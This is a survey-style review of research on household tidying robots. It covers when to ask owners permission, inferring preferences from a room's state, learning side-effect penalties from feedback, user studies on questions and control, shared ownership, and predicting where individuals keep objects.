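The building also has a third box and a third door, but the robot would gain nothing by changing them whatever the person allowed, so it shouldn't ask about them. To find the features that matter, the algorithm first plans as if everything were free, which gives the carpet route. It then locks the carpet and plans again, which adds box 1 and door 2. It keeps locking combinations of the features found so far until no new ones appear. In this example it can skip 11 of the 16 combinations because earlier plans already cover them.

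Suppose the person has said that door 2 may be opened. The robot now has a safe 20-second route and can ask about one more feature. It scores each possible question q by its maximum regret:

MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

Here c is the set of features the person would really allow, u(q, c) is the value of the best permitted route after the answer to q, and q′ is any other question of the same size. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and box 1 is free. The robot then takes a 20-second route, whereas asking about box 1 would have led to a 14-second one, so the regret is 6 seconds. If it asks about either box, the worst case is that the box is locked and the carpet is free, for a regret of 10 seconds. The robot should therefore ask about the carpet, because that question has the smallest worst-case regret, which makes it the minimax-regret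 question. A question can also cover several features, as in Zhang and colleagues' "Is it okay if I move Box 1 or Box 2?" If the robot can ask about two features, the best pair here is the carpet and box 1, with a worst-case regret of 4 seconds.

The calculation doesn't require an estimate of how likely the person is to say yes, so it suits a robot on its first day in a home.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets in random places, over 1,500 trials. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty and most other squares carried one, so the robot could find a better route if it had permission to cross carpets. Before moving, it could ask one question about k carpets. The algorithm always found a question as good as the one from an exhaustive search, and its computing time grew much more slowly with k. Chain of Adversaries, a heuristic that builds a question greedily,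 one worst case at a time, was faster and did well when k was small, but its questions got worse as k grew. The gap was largest for questions about four carpets when all ten mattered. Once the robot could ask about nearly every carpet, even random questions worked well.

A poor choice of question gives the robot a slower route but can't cause a forbidden change, because the robot still acts only on permissions it has received. Approximate versions of the method are therefore acceptable in larger environments.

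The regret criterion comes from earlier work by Regan and Boutilier. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), they needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably best plan in a problem with 50 unknown rewards. Two questions per unknown reward is a lot to ask of someone who wants a desk tidied. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) adds that minimax regret bounds the regret after the questions are answered, but does not limit in advance how many questions are needed to reach a chosen bound.

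### When the robot has no permitted plan

The 2018 method starts from a plan the robot already knows to be safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that has no such plan. The robot asks about one feature at a time, aiming to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before it either finds a permitted plan or proves that none exists. To do this, it does need a probability that each feature is free to change.

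Suppose the robot can wipe the desk only if it moves the laptop and also either stacks the papers or lifts the lamp. The probability that the owner permits it is 0.5 for the laptop and 0.6 for each of the others. (The numbers are from the paper, but the desk example is not.) The robot should ask about the laptop first, even though the owner is less likely to say yes, because both plans involve moving it and a refusal rules out both. This takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 if the robot pursues the likeliest permissions first.

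Zhang and colleagues turn this into a score. The robot has two obstacles to clear (the laptop and the papers-or-lamp choice) and two plans that refusals could rule out. An item's score is the probability of a yes times the share of obstacles a yes would clear, plus the probability of a no times the share of plans a no would rule out. The laptop scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and the papers and the lamp each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5.

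The simple score can lead to extra questions when the whole job is unlikely to be allowed. If the probabilities are 0.9 for the laptop and 0.1 for the papers and the lamp, the robot still asks about the laptop first and needs 2.71 questions on average. With a more elaborate score that also estimates the chance that any plan is allowed, it asks about the papers first and needs 2.09. In 200 random layouts for each setting, with 10 to 14 carpets, both scores came close to the fewest possible questions. Calculating the best question exactly took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets.

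These savings would probably be smaller for a robot tidying a desk. A robot on its way to a switch can ignore most of the building, but when the job is to clear a desk, every object on it matters, so thirty objects could mean thirty questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking about a single box if the person is known to treat all boxes alike. A tidying robot could similarly ask whether it may throw out all supermarket receipts, provided the owner does treat them all alike.

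Permissions can also be conditional. For example, the robot may be allowed to open a door if it closes it again. When Zhang and colleagues allowed questions about such conditions, the greedy heuristic selected a two-part question about door 2, covering whether the robot could open it and whether it could leave it open. Their algorithm instead selected a question about door 2 and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step. For a desk, the equivalent is permission to lift the papers while wiping as long as the robot puts them back where they were.

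### Evidence in the room as found

Some preferences are visible before the robot asks anything. A person who didn't care about a vase in the middle of the room would probably have knocked it over by now, so an intact vase is evidence that someone has been walking around it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. The robot considers what a person, Alice, might have done before it arrived, and looks for the preferences that best explain the room:

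p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), summed over every past that ends in s₀

Here s₀ is the room as the robot finds it, and θ is a list of weights for how much Alice likes or dislikes each feature, such as a broken vase. In the model, Alice usually picks the better action but sometimes slips, and she slips less often when more is at stake. The algorithm chooses the θ that makes s₀ most probable, starting from a mild assumption that the weights are small.

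Each time Alice uses her desk without scattering a neat stack of papers, the robot gains evidence that she cares about the stack. Suppose she has a 10% chance of scattering it at each use if she doesn't care about it and a 1% chance if she does. After 20 uses, a stack she doesn't care about would still be neat with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and one she cares about with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. A robot that began with even odds and finds the stack still neat should therefore be 87% sure that she cares. After only one use, it should be 52% sure.

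Effort is even better evidence of what people care about. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards, which nobody would have built without caring about it. The same reasoning applies to the finished Lego car on the desk. It is much harder to tell whether the owner wants the receipt, because leaving a slip of paper on a desk takes no effort. If the owner had clipped it to a warranty card, that effort would be some evidence that they wanted to keep it.

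Shah and colleagues tested the method in small gridworlds, each with an instruction that left something out. They compared it with following the instruction literally, penalizing any change from the room's initial state, and using a relative reachability penalty.

| World | Literal instruction | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
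| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the instruction covers it | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the instruction omits it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's usual path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

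In the train world, the robot with the deviation penalty immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. The battery worlds are closer to tidying because the robot has to change something. Both penalties count using up a battery as damage. The robot using the inference method saw that one battery was gone and the train was running, inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and delivered the other battery. It also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries, but this happened to do no harm.

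The far-away vase shows the main weakness. Alice had no reason to go near it, so the fact that it was unbroken gave no evidence of her wishes, and the robot walked through it. The same thing could happen with a box of letters on top of a wardrobe. The robot avoided the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because she would have walked past the vase in some of the histories it then considered.

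The robot also has to guess how long Alice has been acting. It learned little when it assumed too short a time. When its guess was too long, it still learned what to leave alone, but it stopped harvesting apples because it inferred that someone who had picked only two in 100 steps didn't want them much.

The biggest problem for a tidying robot is that the algorithm treats the room as the product of Alice's wishes, so in a messy room it will tend to favor the mess. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, acknowledge that a room that is messy because Bob is too busy to clean it doesn't reveal how clean he would like it. Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward to the instructed one, with a weight they tuned. They suggest separating what Alice was trying to do from what she was trying not to disturb. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning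 preferences by looking at the world*, say that ideally the robot would notice where the instruction and the room conflict and ask Alice about it. On the desk, the robot would ask about the Lego car, because "clean up" might cover it but somebody clearly put effort into it.

The gridworld version considers every possible past, which isn't feasible in a real room. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead trained neural networks to simulate events backwards from the present state. In a physics simulator, their program learned to reproduce a skill, such as a cheetah figure balancing on its front leg, from as little as one moment of it. This method scales better, but the simulated cheetah's pose depends only on its own movements, while the state of a desk may reflect what several people did over several months.

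### Learning from approvals and corrections

Once a robot has started work, it can learn from people's reactions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) that a robot can treat both the state of a room and a person's praise or punishment as choices that reveal what the person wants.

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) use feedback to learn a penalty for side effects the robot wasn't told about. They object that Zhang and colleagues' robot abandons the task if it has no permitted plan, even though the person might accept a little dirt on a rug to get it done. Their robot puts its task first and reduces side effects within a slack, which is the loss in task performance the person will accept. To find the smallest slack that avoids all side effects, the robot plans once with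 every action available and once without the harmful ones, then takes the difference in performance. In the vase example, the first path takes 20 seconds and the second takes 22, so the slack is two seconds.

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback in simulated box-pushing and driving tasks. In the box-pushing task, pushing the box across a rug dirties the rug.

- With approval, the robot asks about randomly chosen actions and the person accepts or rejects each one. Strict approval rejects every side effect, and lenient approval rejects only severe ones.
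- With correction, the person watches the robot work, stops it before a bad action and names a better one.
- With demonstration, the person does the task and the robot treats any difference from its own plan as a mistake.

The robot then trains a statistical model on the answers to predict the penalty for actions it hasn't asked about. Corrections needed the fewest examples, but someone has to watch the robot the whole time. Strict approval greatly reduced side effects after 500 answers. Lenient approval did less well because the robot learned nothing from it about mild damage. Demonstrations didn't always help, even in large numbers. Demonstrations and corrections can also make a robot too cautious. For example, if the owner moves the receipt to a drawer, the robot may conclude that a tray would have been wrong.

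These methods depend on the robot being able to represent what matters to the person. When the researchers removed the floor surface from the robot's description of the world, it could no longer connect the person's objections with the rug, and it learned less well from every kind of feedback. A robot that records both receipts and flyers as "paper" would have the same trouble, because its owner would seem to approve and reject the same action at random.

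In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let the robot choose which situations to ask about and what form of feedback to request. The robot groups similar situations and asks more in the groups where its predictions have been wrong. To choose a format, it weighs how informative each one has been against the effort it requires from the person and the chance of getting a reply. In four simulated tasks, this method reduced side effects at least as well as the alternatives they tried. In the vase task, where some damage was unavoidable, the robot's caution raised its average cost of reaching the goal to 63.0, compared with 36.0 for a robot that ignored vases and 54.5 for one that knew all the penalties from the start.

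### Rearranging the room in advance

Sometimes moving the vase is easier than teaching the robot about vases. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. The robot shows the person a few examples of how it would do the job, the person estimates the damage, and then picks the change to the room with the highest value of

damage prevented − cost of the change

In a box-pushing task, knocking over the vase or pushing the box over the rug carries a penalty of 5. Moving the vase to a corner carries a penalty of 1, so it is worth doing if the robot would otherwise hit the vase even once. The 24 possible changes also included taking up the rug, covering it with a protective sheet and blocking off part of the room. After seeing at most five examples of the robot's route, the simulated person could choose a change that prevented all the damage. Considering only three varied options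 worked about as well as considering all 24. Shaping the room also helped when the robot had no harmless route and feedback could only limit the damage.

The person has to predict what the robot will do from a few examples, and a change that suits one task may interfere with another. With tidying, an owner who has to put every valued object out of reach before the robot starts also ends up doing much of the robot's job. Lasting changes make more sense, such as a shelf the robot never touches or a tray where it can put anything it isn't sure about.

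### The receipt, calculated

The till receipt example shows how much such a tray helps. As in the earlier calculation, p is the probability that the receipt is rubbish, and the owner always answers questions correctly. The penalties below are illustrative, and this time the owner minds clutter more, relative to a lost receipt, than before.

| Action | Cost if rubbish | Cost if wanted | Expected loss |
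|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 0 | 100 | 100 × (1 − p) |
| Leave | 5 | 0 | 5p |
| Ask | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Put in tray | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the tray, the robot should leave the receipt when p is below 0.4 (5p < 2), discard it when p is above 0.98 (100 × (1 − p) < 2), and ask in between.

The loss a robot expects if it has to decide without an answer is what decision theorists call the value of information, and the robot should ask only if asking causes no more loss than this. Here the value is the smaller of 5p and 100 × (1 − p). At p = 0.5 it is 2.5, so a question that causes a loss of 2 is barely worth asking. The value peaks at about 4.8, when p is about 0.95, so the robot should never ask if asking causes a loss of more than 4.8. It gains most from asking when it is fairly sure the receipt is rubbish, because it is then closest to throwing the receipt away.

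With the tray, which has a penalty of 1, the two thresholds move to 0.2 and 0.99. Between them, the robot should use the tray and, as in the earlier example, never ask.

If a question costs less than the tray, asking is again the best choice for some values of p. For example, if the owner is sitting at the desk and a question costs only 0.5, the robot should ask whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.995. The tray's cost can also rise, because someone eventually has to sort it, and finding the right slip of paper among fifty may cost more than 2.

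The tray may also be worse for a wanted receipt than for rubbish. Suppose the refund period is about to end, and putting a wanted receipt in the tray now carries a loss of 20, while rubbish there still carries a loss of 1. The tray's expected loss is then 20 − 19p. The robot should leave the receipt when p is below 0.4, ask when p is between 0.4 and about 0.947, use the tray from there up to about 0.988, and discard the receipt above that.

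One answer can also settle several cases. If the desk holds three receipts that the owner regards alike, using the tray for all three carries a total penalty of 3, while asking a single question still carries a penalty of 2. Asking about a general rule may therefore be worthwhile when asking about one receipt isn't, especially if the robot remembers the answer next week.

### A known list, true answers, one owner

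These methods assume that the robot has a list of everything that might matter. Zhang and colleagues state that the robot is given its features and that the person understands them. That is reasonable for carpets and doors. But on a desk, what matters may be that a receipt is for a faulty kettle, and a robot without a feature for this can't ask about it.

They also assume that people answer truthfully and correctly. In the experiments on asking permission, a program supplied the answers. A real owner may say "bin it" without looking up. If that happens with one wanted receipt in twenty, the expected loss from asking rises from 2 to 2 + 5 × (1 − p). Without a tray, the robot should then ask only when p is between 0.7 and about 0.979, and leave the receipt alone when p is below 0.7. Showing the owner the receipt might be worth the extra few seconds. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge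 that people respond slowly and make mistakes, and leave methods for handling this to future work.

The assumption of a single user is the hardest to meet in a shared home. Zhang and colleagues leave robots with several users for later research. If one partner truthfully tells the robot that a receipt is rubbish, the list of permitted changes allows the robot to throw it away, even if the other partner was planning to use it to return the kettle on Saturday.

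## What people say about robots handling their belongings

The receipt calculation depends on how bad it is to lose something, how annoying it is to be asked a question, and who has the right to answer it. The formal work mostly makes assumptions about these, which interviews, home studies and surveys can check, although most of the people questioned have never lived with a robot that picks things up.

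### How homes are organized

In *Exploring the role of robots in home organization*, Pantofaru, Takayama and colleagues (2012) used need finding, in which designers interview people about their current problems before deciding what to build. The researchers asked about successes and failures in keeping a home organized, practical matters, and family dynamics. They argue that household chores are hard to give to robots, partly for technical reasons and partly because people have strong emotions and expectations about their home lives.

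A robot that infers people's wishes from the state of a room will have trouble when their way of organizing it has failed. Suppose a household has a tray for papers that everyone stopped using after a week. The robot could take either the tray or the heap of paper beside it as evidence of where paper belongs. Pantofaru and colleagues offer their design implications as hypotheses to test with future prototypes, so the interviews can suggest when a robot should ask but can't confirm that asking would help.

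In *Robots in the Home*, Cha, Forlizzi and Srinivasa (2015) studied real kitchens because most robotics research takes place in laboratories and leaves out real users. They published an open dataset of these kitchens and used it for a first attempt at object return, which means putting things back where they belong. Later researchers collected placement preferences from many more people online. Object return suits kitchens, where a saucepan usually has a regular place, but a till receipt often has none, and the robot must first decide whether the owner wants to keep it.

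### Chores people would hand over

Researchers in the United States used questionnaires and group interviews to ask 21 people aged 65 to 93, all living independently, what they would want a robot to do at home. The group named 121 tasks, and preferred a robot to a human helper for chores, handling objects and managing information, but a human for personal care and leisure. They worried that a robot might damage the home, be unreliable, take up too much space or do jobs they would rather do themselves. Penalties for side effects don't address the last worry, because even a robot that sorts a drawer perfectly has done something unwanted if its owner enjoys sorting drawers.

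A larger survey, *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels*, is based on 385 valid questionnaires from people aged 65 to 99. On average, they preferred a robot for 33 domestic tasks and a person for 15. People who depended on others for daily care had much the same preferences about chores and handling objects as people who didn't.

In YouGov's 2025 poll of American adults, *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot*, 52% of those aged 18 to 34 were interested, compared with 26% of those aged 55 and older. The poll also reports 86% in favor of robot help with home organization, but this may describe only the people already interested in having a robot, since they made up just 38% of all adults. "Home organization" also covers both stacking plates and sorting letters, and someone may welcome help with only the first.

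The 21 older adults had seen only a video, which the researchers had designed to show the robot at its best. In a separate study, older adults' opinions improved after they watched a real mobile robot do jobs that included organizing household objects. They gave more positive answers to 8 of 12 questions about how useful and easy to use it was, and they were more open to robot help. But a robot has little chance to lose anything during a short demonstration, so we can't tell from one how people would feel after a month of small mistakes.

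### Control over costly mistakes

Throwing away the wrong thing is a costly mistake, so it helps to know how much control people want when mistakes are costly. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34 at an American university, 18 of them women. The participants read about four robots and rated how much control they would feel they had over each. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the ratings, which gives these predictions on a five-point scale:

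| Robot | Predicted sense of control |
|---|---|
| The user steers it | 3.4 |
| It acts alone, as the user has taught it | 2.5 |
| It acts alone, as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A hired operator steers it from a distance | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the operator |

Participants also ranked the robots for eight household tasks, but the researchers left two out of the analysis because the descriptions had confused people. For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants mostly preferred the two robots that act alone. For fetching medicine and preparing a snack for a child with allergies, their overwhelming first choice was the robot they steered themselves, and the manufacturer's autonomous robot came last. They also wanted to be more involved in a task when the helper was a robot than when it was a person.

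Yang and colleagues did not ask about throwing things away. If the pattern carries over, people would let a robot bin sweet wrappers unsupervised but would want a say over documents. The hard part of applying that rule would be getting the robot to recognize which scraps of paper are important. The survey does support letting owners teach the robot their own rules for discarding, since participants felt a robot they had taught was much more controllable than one the manufacturer had programmed. However, they only imagined teaching it, and none had to correct a mistake in what they had taught.

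In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), 326 people watched videos of a robot arm trying to put a disposable water bottle in a trash can. This is closer to the physical act of discarding, but participants judged how reliable the robot seemed after different kinds of failure, not whether the bottle should go in the trash.

*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) includes a harder case, in which a robot is sorting the contents of a storage area for donation or disposal and a woman has stopped to look through a box of personal mementos. The dataset contains 8,707 household scenes, each with several possible actions. Language models wrote the reactions of the people affected, so the dataset is not evidence of what real people want. It does show that stating a preference may not be enough to get a model to follow it. When Han and colleagues told ten vision-language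 models to prioritize a value that conflicted with their usual choices, the models picked the wrong action about 80% of the time.

### How many questions people tolerate

The earlier calculations gave every question a fixed penalty. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured how people experienced questions during a tidying task. Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 wore smart glasses in a laboratory furnished like a home. In each of three rounds, they took five everyday objects out of a box and put them wherever they thought appropriate. The purpose was to teach a household robot who owned each object, what it was for and where it belonged.

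In one round, participants decided for themselves what to tell the robot. In another, the robot asked questions after they had finished tidying, and in the third it asked while they worked. It could ask at most three questions per object, or 15 per round. After each round, participants rated several kinds of burden from 1 to 7.

| Measure | No robot questions | Questions afterwards | Questions during tidying |
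|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Working out what the robot still needed to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| People who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Answering questions was no more work overall than volunteering information, and 16 of the 18 participants preferred one of the rounds with questions. There is only weak evidence that questions during the task were more disruptive, because the difference across the three rounds was not statistically significant. Some participants liked answering with the object in their hands, while others wanted to finish the task first and answer in comfort. One thought only a few of the objects were worth asking about, and another wanted a way to pause the questions when busy.

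Hu and colleagues fixed the limit at three questions per object and didn't try others, so these results don't establish a maximum number of questions. They also recruited a young convenience sample for a single session of about an hour, which left little time for the novelty to wear off. The participants did the tidying themselves, and a person who has handed the job to a robot to do something else may find 15 questions about five objects much more annoying.

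The result about recall is relevant to a robot working alone, because if it saves its questions until the owner comes home, the owner may not remember why the receipt was on the desk. Hu and colleagues suggest keeping a record of the action and location, with the user's permission, and showing it when the robot asks later. For the receipt, the record could be a photograph of it next to the kettle box.

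Asking people to compare options in pairs quickly produces too many questions. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, full coverage this way required 153 comparisons. The researchers stopped the session after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, and fitting all the comparisons into that time would leave less than 12 seconds for each. The study also let participants describe what they wanted in their own words. For tidying, one sentence such as "keep anything with a warranty" could replace many questions about individual papers.

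### Trying, refusing and asking for help

People's willingness to let a robot try a task depends partly on how often it succeeds. For *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Each participant considered 16 real robot tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator, and saw different combinations of information about past performance and likely failures. They then rated statements such as "I would feel comfortable with this robot performing this task in my own home".

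People were more comfortable when the robot's success rate was higher, and that rate accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their ratings. Descriptions of how the robot might fail didn't make people more comfortable, although most found them useful. One participant said that a success rate below 70% "felt iffy". The robot's estimated success rate averaged only about 76% when participants were most confident it would succeed, so some people may expect too much of it.

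Another 14 people watched a real robot repeatedly try to put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby. They expressed more personal concerns about damage, including what a dropped can would do to a ceramic tile floor. Both groups judged whether the robot could do what it was told. By that standard, a robot that neatly throws away a receipt someone wanted has succeeded. Sheidlower and colleagues did not include a robot that declined the task, so their results can't show whether people prefer a failed attempt to a refusal.

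A robot can refuse an instruction and offer to do something else. In a workplace scene from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a supervisor tells a robot to carry an overloaded crate. The robot can lift it anyway, refuse and express concern, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. Similarly, a robot tidying the desk can decline to bin the receipt but still clear it away into the tray. This gives the owner most of what they asked for, so a survey that offers only "try" and "refuse" would miss the most useful option.

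People disagree about robots that ask for help after a mistake. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), some participants found such a request clear and were glad to help. Others doubted the robot's intelligence or thought it was passing its responsibility on to them. Asking these people a question takes their time and also lowers their confidence in the robot somewhat.

Explaining a failure seems to be a safer choice. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), a study of robots fetching medical items, 63.9% of participants preferred a spoken explanation after a failure, and their preferences didn't vary significantly with the type of failure. Over repeated trials, participants became less confused but more frustrated. How people react to a single apology in a laboratory may therefore be a poor predictor of how they would react to repeated apologies at home.

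### Whose word counts

Legal ownership doesn't settle who should decide what happens to an object. *Whose Is This?* (2026) draws on research into psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is one's own whatever the law says. Using or even touching an object strengthens this feeling, so a mug that one partner bought and the other drinks from every morning may feel like it belongs to both. *Who Owns That?* (2026) allows for shared ownership by asking people to divide 100 ownership points among the parties in each of 42 short scenarios. Even an accurate split wouldn't be enough for the robot to decide what to do, because someone with 30 points may still have good reason to object when the person with 70 wants to throw the object away.

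Parents tend to set the rules for children's things. In *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) worked with ten families to plan how a mobile robot could remind them about household routines, and eight families then lived with it for four days. Most of the reminders were for the children. In one example, a robot that sees toys scattered in a room finds a child and reminds the child to pick them up. The child then decides where each toy goes, so the robot doesn't have to guess which half-built tower is still in use.

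Parents appreciated having to give fewer reminders, but interviews also revealed tensions over timing, authority and family dynamics. The families had already told the researchers they were interested, so less enthusiastic households might have had more trouble. The robot also only moved around and spoke, and a child who tolerates its reminders may react very differently if it takes their tower apart.

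Children can also object to the rules themselves. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), a father asked whether he could stop the robot from answering his daughter's homework questions. She said no, and later pointed out that she could still ask Google. A tidying rule would be harder for a child to get around, since she can't get back a drawing the robot has thrown away.

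*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a program that chooses between people's conflicting preferences. It uses whether each person is for, against or neutral about each option, and any arguments they give. "I need it for the refund" would be a good argument against binning a receipt, but the robot has to consult the partner who needs the refund before it acts. *COMMET* (2025) covers what happens when a second person gives orders while the robot is working. It uses a language model to predict, from five earlier cases, how "the user" would want the conflict resolved, which assumes that the robot already knows which of the two people is the user.

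A cautious rule would let either partner have the robot move the receipt to the tray, but the robot would throw it away only if both agreed. This would protect the partner who wants to return the kettle, but the robot could ask up to twice as many questions about discarding.

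## Predicting where a particular person keeps things

Even when a robot knows whose mug it is holding, it also has to know where that person keeps mugs. Few people could write down all their rules for where things go, so most methods start from a handful of examples, such as the things already on someone's shelves, and predict where the same person would put everything else. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four factors behind these choices: whether a place is practical, whether it suits the person's habits, whether the objects in it are related, and whether it fits common sense. People who weigh these factors differently can organize their things in opposite ways.

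### Two residents and one mug

In *Household navigation and manipulation for everyday object rearrangement tasks*, Iyer, Pal and colleagues (2023) had a robot put a mug away for two users, whose preferences they drew from a model of many people's choices. The first user wanted the mug in the kitchen, preferably on the counter, otherwise in the sink. The second wanted it in the living room, preferably on the table, otherwise on the shelf. If the mug had to go in the living room, the first user preferred the shelf.

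The table turns these preferences into scores. The numbers are illustrative, but their order follows the two users' rankings.

| Place for the mug | First resident | Second resident | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen counter | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen sink | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Living-room shelf | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Living-room table | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A robot that follows the average puts every mug on the living-room shelf, which is neither resident's first choice. If the two live together, the robot also has to find out whose mug it is. Hu and colleagues designed their question-asking system to look for such gaps. It lists the jobs the robot could do with an object, works out what information each job requires, and asks only for what is missing. For example, if the robot already knows who owns a cup, it asks where the cup goes.

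Learning individual habits isn't worth the trouble for every object. For Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, 200 people rated how fixed the place of each of 15 common objects was, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). Toothbrushes scored high, chargers scored low, and mugs fell in between. The program then estimates the probability that an object is in a given room:

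probability = α × (estimate for this person) + (1 − α) × (average over people)

The weight α is 1 for objects rated 3.8 or lower and falls steadily to 0 for those rated 4.3 or higher, so an object rated 4.05 gets half of each estimate. When participants compared predictions without knowing which method produced them, they favored the personal ones mainly for objects without a fixed place. The study is about finding lost objects and bases the personal estimate on a short personality test, but the same weighting would make sense for putting things away. A robot could return toothbrushes to the bathroom on its first day without asking, and ask only where the charger goes.

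### Borrowing from people with similar habits

Online shops recommend products by finding customers with similar tastes, a technique called collaborative filtering. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, applied it to shelves. Their program predicts whether a person would put two objects together, with 1 for the same shelf and 0 for different shelves:

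predicted rating = μ + b_pair + b_user + s · t

Here μ is the average of all known ratings, b_pair is how much more often than average people put these two objects together, and b_user is how much this person tends to group things in general. The last term captures individual taste. It multiplies two short lists of numbers, s for the pair of objects and t for the person, entry by entry and adds up the results. The total is positive if this kind of person likes to keep this kind of pair together.

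Suppose μ is 0.375, b_pair for flour and sugar is 0.15, and two residents each have a b_user of 0. The taste term is +0.3 for the resident who groups baking ingredients and −0.3 for the one who sorts by packaging type. The predictions are 0.825 for the first resident and 0.225 for the second, which round to "yes" and "no". Without the taste term, both residents get 0.525, which rounds to "maybe" and is wrong for both.

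The program sets these numbers by choosing the values that best reproduce the ratings it already has, with a small penalty on large values so that it doesn't fit noise. For a new person, it can look at their shelves and record a 1 for each pair of objects that share a shelf and a 0 for each pair that don't. Like inference from an undisturbed room, this works badly if the shelves are already a mess. The program can also group pairs that people tend to treat alike and ask the person about one pair from each group.

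The last step is to divide the objects among the shelves. Preferences about pairs of objects can conflict. For example, someone may want pasta next to rice and next to tomato sauce, but not want rice next to tomato sauce. The program looks for the division that separates as few strongly linked pairs as possible.

Abdo and colleagues collected 37,597 ratings of 179 pairs of groceries from 1,284 people online. Of these, 47.9% were "no", 29.2% "maybe" and 22.9% "yes", and people often disagreed about the same pair. Given 12 of a new person's ratings, their program predicted 65% of the others exactly, compared with 50% for a method that gave everyone the average rating. Both methods mistook a "yes" for a "no" or the reverse only about 2.5% of the time. The gain came mostly from replacing "maybe" with a definite answer, which a robot needs before it can choose a shelf.

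In a harder test, 15 people arranged 17 groceries on up to six shelves. The researchers removed some of the items and had the program put them back. It misplaced 19% of the items when one was missing and 41% when ten were. Using average ratings instead gave error rates of 36% and 54%. Another 15 people did the same task for strangers' shelves and misplaced 7% of the items when two were missing and 33% when ten were. Since people also made these errors, the shelves probably don't contain enough information for any program to place every item correctly.

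In each of 25 runs, a robot returned two objects to shelves that already held 15 others. It predicted the correct shelf for 82% of the objects. The robot identified objects by markers attached to them, so the trial mainly tested its predictions.

### Turning examples into a rule

Collaborative filtering needs ratings from many other people. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using a language model, which has already learned a lot about household objects from text. The model summarizes a few examples of where one person puts things.

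In one example, a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. The model summarizes this as light-colored clothes in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet. Given this summary and a list of new objects, it then assigns a beige shirt to the drawer and navy socks to the closet. The model can use the same procedure to learn how to handle objects, such as placing shirts gently but tossing socks.

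Wu and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 96 scenarios, each with two to five places and two example objects for each place. The model had to place as many new objects as there were examples.

| Method | New objects in the right place |
|---|---|
| Common sense, with no examples | 45.6% |
| Examples, with no summary | 78.5% |
| Copying the most similar example object | 83.7% |
| Examples summarized by the model | 91.2% |
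| Examples summarized by a person | 97.5% |

General knowledge helps little here, as the first row shows. Without examples, the model made sensible choices, but they often weren't what the person wanted. Summarizing the examples as a written rule first raised accuracy by about 13 points over using them directly. The owner can also read and correct a written rule. When the summaries failed, they usually either listed the example objects, which doesn't help with new ones, or merged two places, such as the top and bottom drawers, into "drawers".

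For the physical trials, the researchers tested a one-armed wheeled robot in a room with objects on the floor. They ran each of eight scenarios three times, with ten objects per run, and the robot put 85.0% of the 240 objects in the right place. Each object took 15 to 20 seconds.

- The overhead camera located 92.5% of the objects.
- The image classifier put 95.5% of those in the right category.
- The language model chose the right place and the right way of handling for all of them, given the category.
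- The robot carried out the chosen movement successfully for 96.2%.

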